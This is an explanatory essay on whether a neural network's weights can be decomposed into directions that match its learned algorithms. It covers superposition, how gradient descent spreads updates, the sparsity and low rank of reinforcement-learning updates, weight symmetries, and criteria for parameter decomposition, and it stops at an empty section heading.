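# Can a neural network's weights be decomposed into directions that match its learned algorithms?

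## The dispute over where a network keeps what it has learned

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Programmers do not choose these numbers. They start with random values and run gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. After enough rounds, the network can translate a sentence or recognise a face. The steps it follows to do this are its learned algorithm. Nobody has written them down, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) states the field's core hypothesis that models learn algorithms people could understand, because such structure helps them predict, but that training does not reward legibility. He compares the work to taking apart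 a compiled program.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights are the right place to look for what a network has learned. Some sceptics argue that things in the outside world leave imprints in the weights through the training data, but that nothing about gradient descent confines an imprint to one spot. They conclude that studying the weights, or the values the network computes from them, is close to hopeless, and that it would make more sense to study the outside influences themselves. Other researchers accept that an imprint need not sit in any particular weight or group of weights, but reject the conclusion. They argue that a list of weights is only one way to describe a network, and that another description might divide the learned algorithm into its natural parts, even if those parts do not match any unit that engineers built into the network.

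Much here depends on what counts as a "spot", and that takes some vocabulary.

### Weights, neurons and directions

A network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative sums with zero. For example, a neuron that makes this adjustment and has weights 2 and −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. The inputs 1 and 4 give −2, so it passes on 0. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. Activations depend on the input, while weights stay fixed once training ends.

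Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's inputs are the activations of the previous layer. The weights of a layer form a matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each neuron. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The blog essay *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?* mentions a well-known kind, the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head makes "Curie" a more likely next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that tags each word with the word before it, so even this small algorithm spans more than one unit of the architecture.

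The two weights of the neuron above correspond to the point (2, −1) on a plane. A network with a billion weights is likewise a point in a space of a billion dimensions, called its weight space. A layer's activations on a given input are a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A direction in weight space is a fixed pattern of changes to the weights, such as raising the first by 1, lowering the second by 1 and leaving the others unchanged.

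A basis is the set of axes used to write down a point's coordinates. The standard basis gives each weight, or each neuron, its own axis, but this is a convention. The point (3, 1) is also 2 steps along the direction (1, 1) plus 1 step along (1, −1), so the same point has coordinates 2 and 1 on those axes.

Whether training's imprint on the weights looks scattered or concentrated depends on the choice of axes. Suppose some influence in training shifts each of a thousand weights by 0.01, some up and some down. Listed weight by weight, this is a thousand tiny changes. In a basis whose first axis follows that pattern of ups and downs, it is a single change of length about 0.32 along that axis, with zeros on all the others.

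The same holds inside a single matrix. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, measures how far its input points along one direction and writes that amount along another. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) reads the direction (1, 1) and writes the direction (1, −1). The input (3, 1) has a dot product of 3 + 1 = 4 with (1, 1), so the output is (4, −4). The input (2, −2) has a dot product of zero, so the output is zero. The matrix performs one operation, but that operation uses all four entries and can't be identified from any one of them.

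### Why one neuron often serves several purposes

Researchers at first had some success interpreting individual neurons. *Zoom In*, an essay on networks that process images, describes circuits of connected neurons that detect a circle by combining curves, and a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Some circuits apply simple logic, such as AND and OR, to visual features. The dispute arose largely because many other neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

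The usual explanation is superposition: a network can store more features than it has neurons, at the price of some interference between them. A small case shows how. Imagine a layer that passes on just two numbers, which may be negative, in a network that has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about cooking, and whether it contains computer code. Two numbers cannot give each feature an axis of its own. They can, however, give each a direction, spaced evenly around a circle at 120 degrees:

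- French: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by computing how far the activation points along that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. A French text with no cooking or code in it scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, which become 0, so the reading is exact. A French recipe produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and scores only 0.5 for French and 0.5 for cooking. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and every score is 0.

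This trade-off is worthwhile when the features rarely occur together, and most features of text are absent from most texts. Large layers also have far more room than this example suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows much faster than the number of dimensions.

Someone who looked only at the first of the two numbers would see it go up for French and down for both cooking and code. This happens because the number measures position along an axis that matches none of the three topics, not because the measurement is wrong or a hidden concept unites them.

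Superposition is not the only cause. Even with two features and two neurons, a network may write French as (1, 1) and cooking as (1, −1). The next layer can then recover both without error, because its own weights can undo the rotation. The network predicts just as well either way, so its training error gives gradient descent no reason to prefer one neuron per feature. (This freedom has limits. Where neurons replace negative sums with zero, they treat their own axes differently from all other directions, and this can favour features that line up with single neurons.)

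### Three things that "no single spot" could mean

The sceptical argument is strongest if "no single spot" means that no single weight or neuron holds an imprint. This is mostly true of large networks, and both sides accept it. Researchers may still learn from studying the weights, just as neuroscientists have learned a good deal about vision even though it depends on many cells working together.

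The reply is weaker than it may seem, because any change to the weights, however arbitrary, lies along one axis of some basis. The thousand small shifts would have collapsed into one coordinate even if a random number generator had produced them. For the reply to succeed, a single set of directions would have to separate many parts of the algorithm at once, and researchers would need a way to find that set without knowing the algorithm beforehand. The reply shows that such a set could exist but gives no evidence that it does.

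"No single spot" could also mean that no single direction, in any basis, holds what the network has learned. This is a much stronger, empirical claim. So far most of the relevant evidence comes from activation space, where there is also a theoretical reason to expect some concentration. A language model has to distinguish passages in which facts about kings matter from passages in which they do not. Several later computations use that distinction, and sharing one representation is more efficient than maintaining several incomplete copies. This argument does not carry over to weight space, since computations that share a signal may still be scattered across the weights. The sceptical answer is that a concept may work without any such shared representation, through many independent traces that each contribute a little and track what the concept refers to only in combination.

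Sparse autoencoders provide a partial test. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller program that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Some of these directions affect behaviour. In one small language model, removing a direction associated with gender changed the probabilities of pronouns. Others turned out to be less specific than they first appeared. According to *The Story So Far*, one that researchers had taken to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the subject. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites that decision in its case against mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

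These disappointments count against one method of finding directions in activation space, but a network may still have compact parts. Some concepts may need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle, which takes two. Activation space may also be the wrong place to search. An activation reflects what a network has computed at a given moment, whereas the weights determine what it does with the result. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, co-wrote two posts in January 2025 whose titles suggest a shift from activations to weights: *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* and, less than three weeks later, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*.

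The most radical interpretation is that what matters is only in the world and the data, not in the network. On this view, studying a network's weights is like studying a king through his molecules. He is king because of his place among farmers, bandits and soldiers, and his molecules carry almost no trace of it. Similarly, a language model may well represent the word "king" and the ways people write about kings, but it does not represent kingship as a whole, with its causes and its effects on a kingdom, because only fragments of these reached the training data. Sceptics would say that any abstract features found in a model, such as the many Anthropic reported in Claude 3 Sonnet, are features of text and not of reality.

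No change of basis could answer this objection, because it is not about how the weights are arranged. But it also bears on a different question from which algorithm the network runs, because a network may have a poor grasp of kings and still run a definite algorithm when it completes a sentence about them. Its output probabilities depend only on the input and the weights, so for a given input, any outside influence can affect them only through the weights. External causes and surrounding software may still play a role in the behaviour of a larger system.

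The radical position even leads back to weight space. Asked what a good interpretation would look like, its defence is that one could divide the world into branches, such as plants, animals and fungi, and then write the weight vector as a sum:

weights = part due to plants + part due to animals + part due to fungi + interaction terms

A related suggestion is to group training examples by the gradients they produce, which also decomposes a network into directions. This decomposition sorts by cause, whereas the one described in the reply sorts by function. For example, a network learns to match verbs to their subjects from both texts about plants and texts about animals. Sorting by cause would split that one mechanism between two parts, and the part due to animal texts would mix grammar and spelling with facts about horses. Sorting by function would keep the grammar together regardless of which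 texts it came from.

### Two meanings of "shard"

The word "shard" adds to the confusion because it has two nearly opposite meanings in this debate. In the sceptical argument, shards are pieces of the outside world. In this metaphor, sunlight has broken the world up over the course of history into ever more particular things: plants and animals, then farmers and bandits, then kings and bureaucrats. These shards act on a network from outside, and the network contains only their imprints.

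In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, a shard is something inside the learner. Udell and Noosphere89's reference entry on the theory defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" in neural networks, whether biological or artificial. When a shard leads to reinforcement, the circuits that implement it grow stronger, and it becomes more likely to trigger again in similar circumstances. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, gives an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates. The brain then assigns credit to and strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. After many such episodes, the person has a lasting inclination towards friendship, which influences decisions mainly when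 friends are around or a visit is possible.

In this example, the friend is a shard only in the sceptical argument's sense, and the inclination is a shard only in Pope and Turner's. The change the smile leaves in the brain's connections is an imprint. An imprint need not be a shard in Pope and Turner's sense, since much of what a learner picks up is fact or skill that does not steer behaviour. Their definition covers what a shard does and how it came about, but not where it is found. Under that definition, a shard could be a handful of neurons, a single direction in weight space, or a faint pattern across the entire network.

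## How gradient descent spreads one lesson across many weights

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. The arithmetic of one step in one layer shows why what the network learns is rarely confined to one weight.

### One example in one layer

Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W and passes on the result, y = Wx. Output i is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all inputs j. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would change the loss, the number that measures the network's error. Raising Wᵢⱼ slightly raises output i by that amount times xⱼ and leaves the other outputs alone. If eᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with output i, the loss rises with Wᵢⱼ at the rate eᵢ × xⱼ. For all the weights together, this gives the outer product of the output error and the input:

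gradient = e xᵀ, with eᵢ × xⱼ in row i and column j

The update is the gradient times a small step size, with the sign reversed. Suppose the input is (1, 2), the first output is 0.5 too high and the second is 1 too low. If the loss is half the squared distance from the target, e is simply output minus target, (0.5, −1). A step size of 0.1 gives

update = −0.1 × [[0.5, 1], [−1, −2]] = [[−0.05, −0.10], [0.10, 0.20]]

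All four weights change, but both rows of the update are multiples of (1, 2), so the update is a rank-one matrix. It responds only to the part of an input along (1, 2) and changes the output only along (−0.5, 1). For the same input, the first output is now 0.25 lower and the second 0.5 higher, which halves both errors. The output for the perpendicular input (2, −1) doesn't change. In axes along (1, 2) on the input side and (0.5, −1) on the output side, the update has one entry of −0.25 and three zeros.

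The contrast grows with the size of the layer. With 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, one example can change 16 million weights, but the 8,000 numbers in e and x completely specify the change. The update also affects outputs for inputs that were not in the example. The input (1, 0) overlaps with (1, 2), so its output shifts by (−0.05, 0.10), whether or not that shift is useful.

### Several layers and many examples

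In a deeper network, each layer has its own error. An input to a layer affects the loss through every output it feeds, so its error is the sum of those outputs' errors, each multiplied by the connecting weight, or Wᵀe in matrix form. This becomes the output error of the layer below, except that a neuron that replaced a negative sum with zero transmits no error. Repeating the calculation down to the first layer gives each matrix its own e and x, and therefore its own rank-one update. Together, these updates form one direction in weight space that spans all the layers.

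A language model applies the same matrices at every token (a word or piece of a word), so a text of 1,000 tokens contributes up to 1,000 outer products to each matrix's gradient. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) derive this for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each token's rank-one gradient includes a factor for how well the answer scored, and the full gradient is the average of these token gradients. They take the result as support for the finding that a single rank-one direction dominates such training, but the algebra alone is not enough to support that finding, because an average of rank-one matrices can have any rank.

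A second example for the layer above has input (2, −1) and error (1, 0), so its gradient is [[2, −1], [0, 0]]. The two gradients add up to [[2.5, 0], [−1, −2]], which has rank two because its rows are not multiples of each other. The top right entry is zero because the two examples' gradients for that weight cancel, so a weight can stay unchanged even when both examples contribute to its update. Whether one direction dominates the sum depends on how similar the inputs and errors are across examples, and that varies with the data and the network.

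### What makes the coordinate axes special

Plain gradient descent does not favour the coordinate axes in the linear parts of a network. Suppose we rotate a layer's inputs, replacing x with Rx, and replace its weights W with WRᵀ. The layer's output stays the same. If e is the error signal at that output, the gradient changes from e xᵀ to e(Rx)ᵀ = (e xᵀ)Rᵀ, so it rotates in the same way as the weights. The original and rotated networks therefore remain rotated copies of each other after every step. If the starting weights are independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero, every orientation is equally likely at the start, and training introduces no preference for the coordinate axes.

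Operations on individual coordinates break this symmetry. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the point is first rotated by 90 degrees, it becomes (1, 1), which the operation leaves unchanged. The two results have different lengths, so no later rotation can turn one into the other.

Transformers contain a large region, the residual stream, where no such operation acts. The stream is a running list of numbers for each token, and layers read from it and write to it through matrices. These matrices could therefore absorb a rotation of the stream, and a large feature should spread thinly across all the coordinates. But Tim Dettmers had found a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters.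 In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates showed extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. It was far above 3 for the trained model's activations, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated those activations.

They then tested the suspects:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, subtracts the average over coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. A version without these two features gave tails that were at least as heavy.
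- Rounding errors could favour some axes. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, and models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original.

In the models with built-in rotations, the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the tails reappeared inside the layers, in the coordinates where the computation took place. That left Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues drew this conclusion only provisionally.

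Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example above, the first gradient was [[0.5, 1], [−1, −2]]. On the first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, which leaves only the signs, so a step size of 0.1 gives the update [[−0.1, −0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]. This update responds to the input direction (1, 1) instead of (1, 2). It therefore changes the output for the input (2, −1) by (−0.1, 0.1), whereas a plain gradient step would leave that output unchanged because (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2). On later steps, the divisors depend on each weight's history, so the update from a single example may not have rank one.

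A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, argues that Adam makes features align with the coordinate axes. Rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterward doesn't change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but it does change the one Adam produces. Caples, one of the post's authors, adds that plain gradient descent doesn't oppose features that lie along the axes. It treats all directions alike, and a random start is very unlikely to pick the axes. He guesses that a preference learned under Adam would survive a switch to plain gradient descent, and he leaves open how the separate statistics Adam keeps for each parameter lead features to align with the axes. Individual coordinates in a trained transformer are therefore not always arbitrary, but the known alignment is partial and falls well short of one feature per coordinate.

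### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

One set of measurements seemed to contradict this spreading. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce texts supplied to it, only 6% to 15% of the weights changed that little. The changes from reinforcement learning were not confined to a few layers, since almost every matrix received a similarly sparse update.

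These sparse updates nevertheless had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. The number of weights an update changes doesn't determine how many directions it needs. If an update changes every entry on the diagonal of a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and nothing else, it changes just 0.025% of the entries but has full rank, because it affects every input direction. In the worked example, by contrast, every entry changed but the update had a rank of one.

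Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well on average, and over 90% of their weights matched those of the original runs. When only the random seed differed between runs, the sets of updated weights overlapped by about 60%, against 37% expected by chance. They attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training on text close to what the model already produced. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-based method applied to unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

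### Whether rounding explains the sparsity

All of these models used bfloat16, a compact number format with a precision of roughly one part in 256. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 full steps in the same direction to change its stored value. They found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The training program accumulates the small changes in a more precise copy of the weights, but most of them have no effect on the next calculation.

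Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested rounding more directly in *RL's Razor* by repeating their training in the finer float32 format. Performance was identical, but the sparsity vanished. Every training method they examined produced full-rank updates. The float32 test also weakens the frozen-weights result, because freezing weights whose stored values would not have changed anyway should make little difference.

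Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that the sparsity is superficial but argue that precision only amplifies it. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is an unreliable test of whether a weight has changed, because larger bfloat16 numbers are spaced further apart. With a test adapted to the format, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. But across five runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the visible changes overlapped more than chance would predict and formed stripes along rows and columns. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates.

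To test causation, they rotated or rearranged the weights of selected layers without changing what the model computed. Overlap with the original run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the shared pattern depends on the pretrained weights, but not that training learned something different after the rotation. The overlap measure compares individual entries, so it would fall just as far if training had made the same change in rotated coordinates. Another of their experiments is harder to explain by coordinates or rounding. Training only the entries that contribute most to a matrix's dominant directions gave the worst results, while training the remaining entries together with the smallest weights closely followed the full run.

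Two runs can change the same weights in unrelated patterns, so overlap in which weights change does not imply that the runs share a direction. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different reinforcement-learning runs do not converge on shared principal directions, whereas supervised runs do. It also finds that sparsity falls during training, as expected if small changes add up to visible ones. Rounding explains most of the exact zeros. The remaining changes do seem to be unevenly distributed, but what the model learned is not confined to a small set of weights.

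### Full rank by count, one direction by effect

Rank counts every direction equally, however little the update moves along it. Singular value decomposition also measures size. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components, ordered from largest to smallest, that each read one direction and write one direction. The directions read are mutually perpendicular, as are the directions written. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, applied it to the total change that reinforcement learning had made to each matrix. They kept only the largest component of each change, enlarged it to the size of the full change and added it to the original model. The resulting model averaged 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. Updates from supervised fine-tuning needed many more components.

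The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, which overstates how well the method works when the original model already did fairly well. If the original scored 45%, the fully trained model 50% and the reconstruction 49.5%, the ratio would be 99%, but the reconstruction would have captured only 90% of the gain. The effect is still striking, even when the training task is far from the test. In one run, a model trained on a simple poker game reached 77% on a mathematics test, and so did its one-component version. Since poker does not teach algebra, the component probably makes existing abilities easier to use.

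Ye and colleagues found that this leading component accounts for only a small part of the total change. The rest is spread across many smaller components, which is why the leading one has to be enlarged to have any effect. According to *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026), the leading component's share grows during early training, and it grows more with LoRA, which restricts updates to low rank from the start.

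The tail may matter for abilities outside mathematics. In one 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the full change with the enlarged leading component lowered a safety score from 86.6 to 82.2 and an instruction-following score from 53.4 to 46.7. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tail preserves these abilities. But the replacement removes the tail and also strengthens the leading component, so either could have caused the losses. Another model's safety score rose from 45.2 to 66.1. It was the only model in the comparison whose training had also included supervised stages.

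The decomposition makes the components perpendicular, but even the leading ones appear to serve much the same function rather than act as separate mechanisms. Cai and colleagues added several of the next-largest components one at a time and found that these also improved reasoning, though less than the first.

### Why a record of updates is not a list of parts

A network's final weights are the starting weights plus every update made during training. Under plain gradient descent, each update is a sum of outer products, each from a known example. This decomposes the network exactly into directions, so one might hope to read its algorithm from the training record.

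The record, however, includes updates whose effects are no longer in the weights. Suppose that, after the first step in the worked example, another example brings the same input (1, 2) with the opposite error, (−0.5, 1). Its update exactly cancels the first, so the record contains two entries but the matrix is back where it began. In real training the overwriting is usually partial. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network both to classify images of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting poorly, since large changes sometimes did no harm and small ones sometimes did. The KL-divergence between the network's answers on the digit task before and after the extra training was a much better predictor. KL-divergence measures how far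 one predicted probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are identical.

The size of an entry in the record also depends on when its example arrived. The first step halved the errors for the input (1, 2), so repeating that example would produce an update half as large, [[−0.025, −0.05], [0.05, 0.10]], because the network has already learned part of the lesson. Grouping similar gradients, or defining shards as recurring patterns in reinforcement-learning updates, could gather such repeats, but it would still sort updates by what caused them rather than by what they do in the network.

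We also can't tell from the finished weights which updates produced them. The two examples that gave the rank-two gradient [[2.5, 0], [−1, −2]] had inputs (1, 2) and (2, −1). An example with input (1, 0) and error (2.5, −1) has gradient [[2.5, 0], [−1, 0]], and one with input (0, 1) and error (0, −2) has gradient [[0, 0], [0, −2]]. These two gradients add up to the same matrix, as do those of infinitely many other pairs of examples.

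## Why a new description of the weights needs a test of what counts as a part

A network's weights can be written as a sum of vectors in infinitely many ways. For example, if a network has only two weights, 5 and 3, the point (5, 3) is the sum of (1, 1) and (4, 2), but also of (100, −7) and (−95, 10). Any vector can be one of the parts, because subtracting it from the weights leaves a remainder that completes the sum. The fact that the proposed parts add up to the weights is therefore no evidence that they match the learned algorithm.

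Two descriptions of a network are trivially exact. One treats the whole network as a single part, which explains nothing. The other lists the network neuron by neuron. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that such a list is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that each neuron serves several purposes. Improving on these two descriptions requires a test that separates good ways of dividing the weights from bad ones.

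### Two mechanisms in one matrix

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two neurons, which passes on its sums unchanged, has learned two operations:

- Mechanism 1 reads the direction (1, 0) and writes (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.707, 0.707).
- Mechanism 2 reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) and writes (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.707, −0.707).

Each is a rank-one matrix, and the layer's weights are their sum:

mechanism 1 = [[0.707, 0], [0.707, 0]]

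mechanism 2 = [[0.424, 0.566], [−0.424, −0.566]]

W = [[1.131, 0.566], [0.283, −0.566]]

Someone who studies the trained network sees only W. The input (0.8, −0.6) has a dot product of 0.8 with (1, 0) and of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with (0.6, 0.8), so it activates only mechanism 1 and produces (0.566, 0.566). The input (0, 1) activates only mechanism 2 and produces (0.566, −0.566). Both neurons respond to both inputs, so someone who studied single neurons would find that each has two functions.

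Singular value decomposition does no better, because its components must be perpendicular on both the reading and the writing side. The two mechanisms write perpendicular directions, but the directions they read have a dot product of 0.6. The rows of W are perpendicular, so the decomposition returns the two neurons instead, with the top row as a component of size 1.26 and the bottom row as one of size 0.63.

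Requiring two rank-one parts, without requiring them to be perpendicular, doesn't single out one decomposition either. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the general rule for a product of two matrices, BA. For any invertible matrix M (one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo), BM times M⁻¹A equals BA. If the columns of B are the directions written and the rows of A are the directions read, infinitely many choices of M give different pairs of rank-one parts that sum to W, including the pair of mechanisms and the pair of neurons.

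Knowing which inputs occur settles the matter. Suppose the data contain only multiples of (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1), and we want two parts such that each input needs just one of them. The part that (0, 1) does not need must output zero for that input, since otherwise removing the part would change the result. The same part must produce the entire output (0.566, 0.566) for (0.8, −0.6). The outputs for two inputs that point in different directions determine a two-by-two matrix, so only one matrix meets both conditions, and it is mechanism 1. The same reasoning gives mechanism 2.

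The same weights would have different parts if the data were different. W maps (2, 1) to (2.83, 0) and (1, −2) to (0, 1.41). Each input uses exactly one neuron, so for a network that received only such inputs, the neuron-by-neuron list would be the right one.

Which description is shorter also depends on how often the two inputs occur together. Their sum is (0.8, 0.4), for which W produces (1.13, 0). This mixture needs both mechanisms but only one neuron. If a share p of the inputs are such mixtures and the rest are the original two, an input needs on average 1 + p mechanisms or 2 − p neurons. The mechanisms therefore give the shorter description only when mixtures make up less than half of the data.

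### Different weights, same function

Many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, which makes it even harder to identify parts by looking at the weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys symmetries, the changes to the weights that leave every output unchanged.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to swap two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer then adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

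Neurons that replace negative sums with zero, called ReLU units, also allow rescaling. The earlier neuron, with weights 2 and −1, had an activation of 5. If the next layer multiplies this by 4, the neuron contributes 20. Doubling the incoming weights to 4 and −2 raises the activation to 10, and halving the outgoing weight to 2 brings the contribution back to 20. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that every ReLU unit has such a free scaling factor, but units that use smooth curves such as the sigmoid or tanh do not. For tanh, Zhao and colleagues list only a change of sign.

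The weights of an attention head can change in more ways without changing its output. To compute how much one token attends to another, a head multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. If the query is (2, 3) and the key is (4, 1), the dot product is 8 + 3 = 11. Doubling the first number in every query and halving the first number in every key gives (4, 3) and (2, 1), and the dot product is still 11.

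*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the general case, in which a change to the key matrix can compensate for any invertible change to the query matrix. Some ways of encoding a token's position restrict this freedom. Sharing one key matrix among several query matrices also restricts it, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that some freedom remains. The product of the query and key matrices stays fixed throughout, as does the product of the two matrices that determine what information the head carries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats these two products as the standard description of a head.

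So a network's weights can move along some directions without changing its algorithm, and the size of a weight or component has no fixed meaning. Suppose the two neurons in W feed another layer. Tripling the second neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the network's output unchanged, but the smaller singular component grows from 0.63 to 1.90 and becomes the larger one. A rule that ordered parts by size would order them differently in two networks that do the same thing. Matrix rank is a safer measure because none of these changes affects it. They also don't affect whether the network needs a part on a given input, as long as the part changes along with the network.

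### Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity

Braun and colleagues look for vectors in weight space, which they call parameter components, that satisfy three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** on inputs like those in training, as few components as possible reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible. They measure this by adding up the ranks of its matrices in all layers.

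In the two-mechanism example, where each input contains just one of the two features, the candidate descriptions compare as follows:

| Description of W | Parts needed per input | Total rank of those parts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix as one part | 1 | 2 |
| Two neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Two mechanisms | 1 | 1 |

All three descriptions are faithful. The whole matrix loses on simplicity and the neurons lose on both counts.

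A faithful description must match the network's weights as well as its behaviour, because the symmetries allow different sets of weights to produce the same outputs. The criteria also allow a part to be spread across the network. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in weight space would implement this fact even if many neurons in several layers held it. Setting the weights along that vector to zero should change the output when the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise.

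The criteria rest on the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the shortest account that still reproduces the thing described. Here the account has to state, for each input, which components are in use and how strongly. Picking out one of C components takes log₂(C) bits. Stating a strength takes some number of bits α for each rank-one piece. The cost for one input is therefore

description length = sum, over the components in use, of (log₂(C) + α × rank)

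With 1,024 components of rank one and 8 bits per strength, describing each component in use takes 18 bits: 10 to identify it and 8 for its strength. If an input uses five components, the description takes 90 bits, whereas listing the strength of every component would take 8,192. For W, also at 8 bits per strength, the description takes 9 bits per input if the parts are the mechanisms, 16 if the whole matrix is the only part, and 18 if the parts are the neurons.

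The same formula determines when two components should count as one. Two rank-one components that are always used together take 36 bits separately, but only 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits as one rank-two component. When an input uses only one of them, the merged component still takes 26 bits, compared with 18 for the single component. Merging saves bits on average if the two are used together on more than about 44% of the inputs that use either.

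That threshold depends on α. As α grows toward infinity, every component ends up with rank one, and if α is zero, everything merges back into the whole network. Braun and colleagues treat α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. The network and its data do not determine α, so the criteria rule out many bad descriptions but do not identify a single correct list of parts. Operations used on every input will also tend to merge, even if they seem different to a person, because the cost depends only on when the network uses them.

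The formula also has a loophole. The components could be a set of specialist networks, each trained from scratch to do one of the original network's tasks, plus a last component equal to the original weights minus all the specialists. These components sum to the original weights, and each task needs only one specialist, but the specialists may have nothing to do with how the original network works. Braun and colleagues close the loophole by requiring that the unused components can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination without changing the output. This decomposition fails the test because removing an unused specialist while keeping the last component leaves that specialist's weights subtracted from the original.

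### Why the parts need not form a basis

A basis contains exactly as many directions as its space has dimensions, so that every point has one set of coordinates. The parts of a network need not satisfy this. Recall the layer that stores three topics in two numbers. The matrix that writes them has one column each for French, cooking and code:

[[1, −0.5, −0.5], [0, 0.87, −0.87]]

The matrix has rank two, so it can be built from two rank-one parts, such as its two neurons. Describing how it handles a French text then requires one part, but a text about cooking or a text with code requires both. Splitting the matrix by columns gives three rank-one parts instead of two, but each text on a single topic then requires only one.

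The same split works for the next layer, which reads the topics back out, even though its parts overlap. On a French text, the part that reads cooking outputs −0.5, which then becomes zero, the same result as if the part were absent. The network therefore doesn't need the cooking part on French texts, even though the part's own output isn't zero.

Three directions are too many for a basis of the two-dimensional activation space. A basis of weight space would need six, because each of these matrices has six weights. The three parts only have to sum to the network's own weights, not build every possible matrix, so "a better basis for the weights" only loosely describes what researchers are looking for.

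### How many circuits fit in one network

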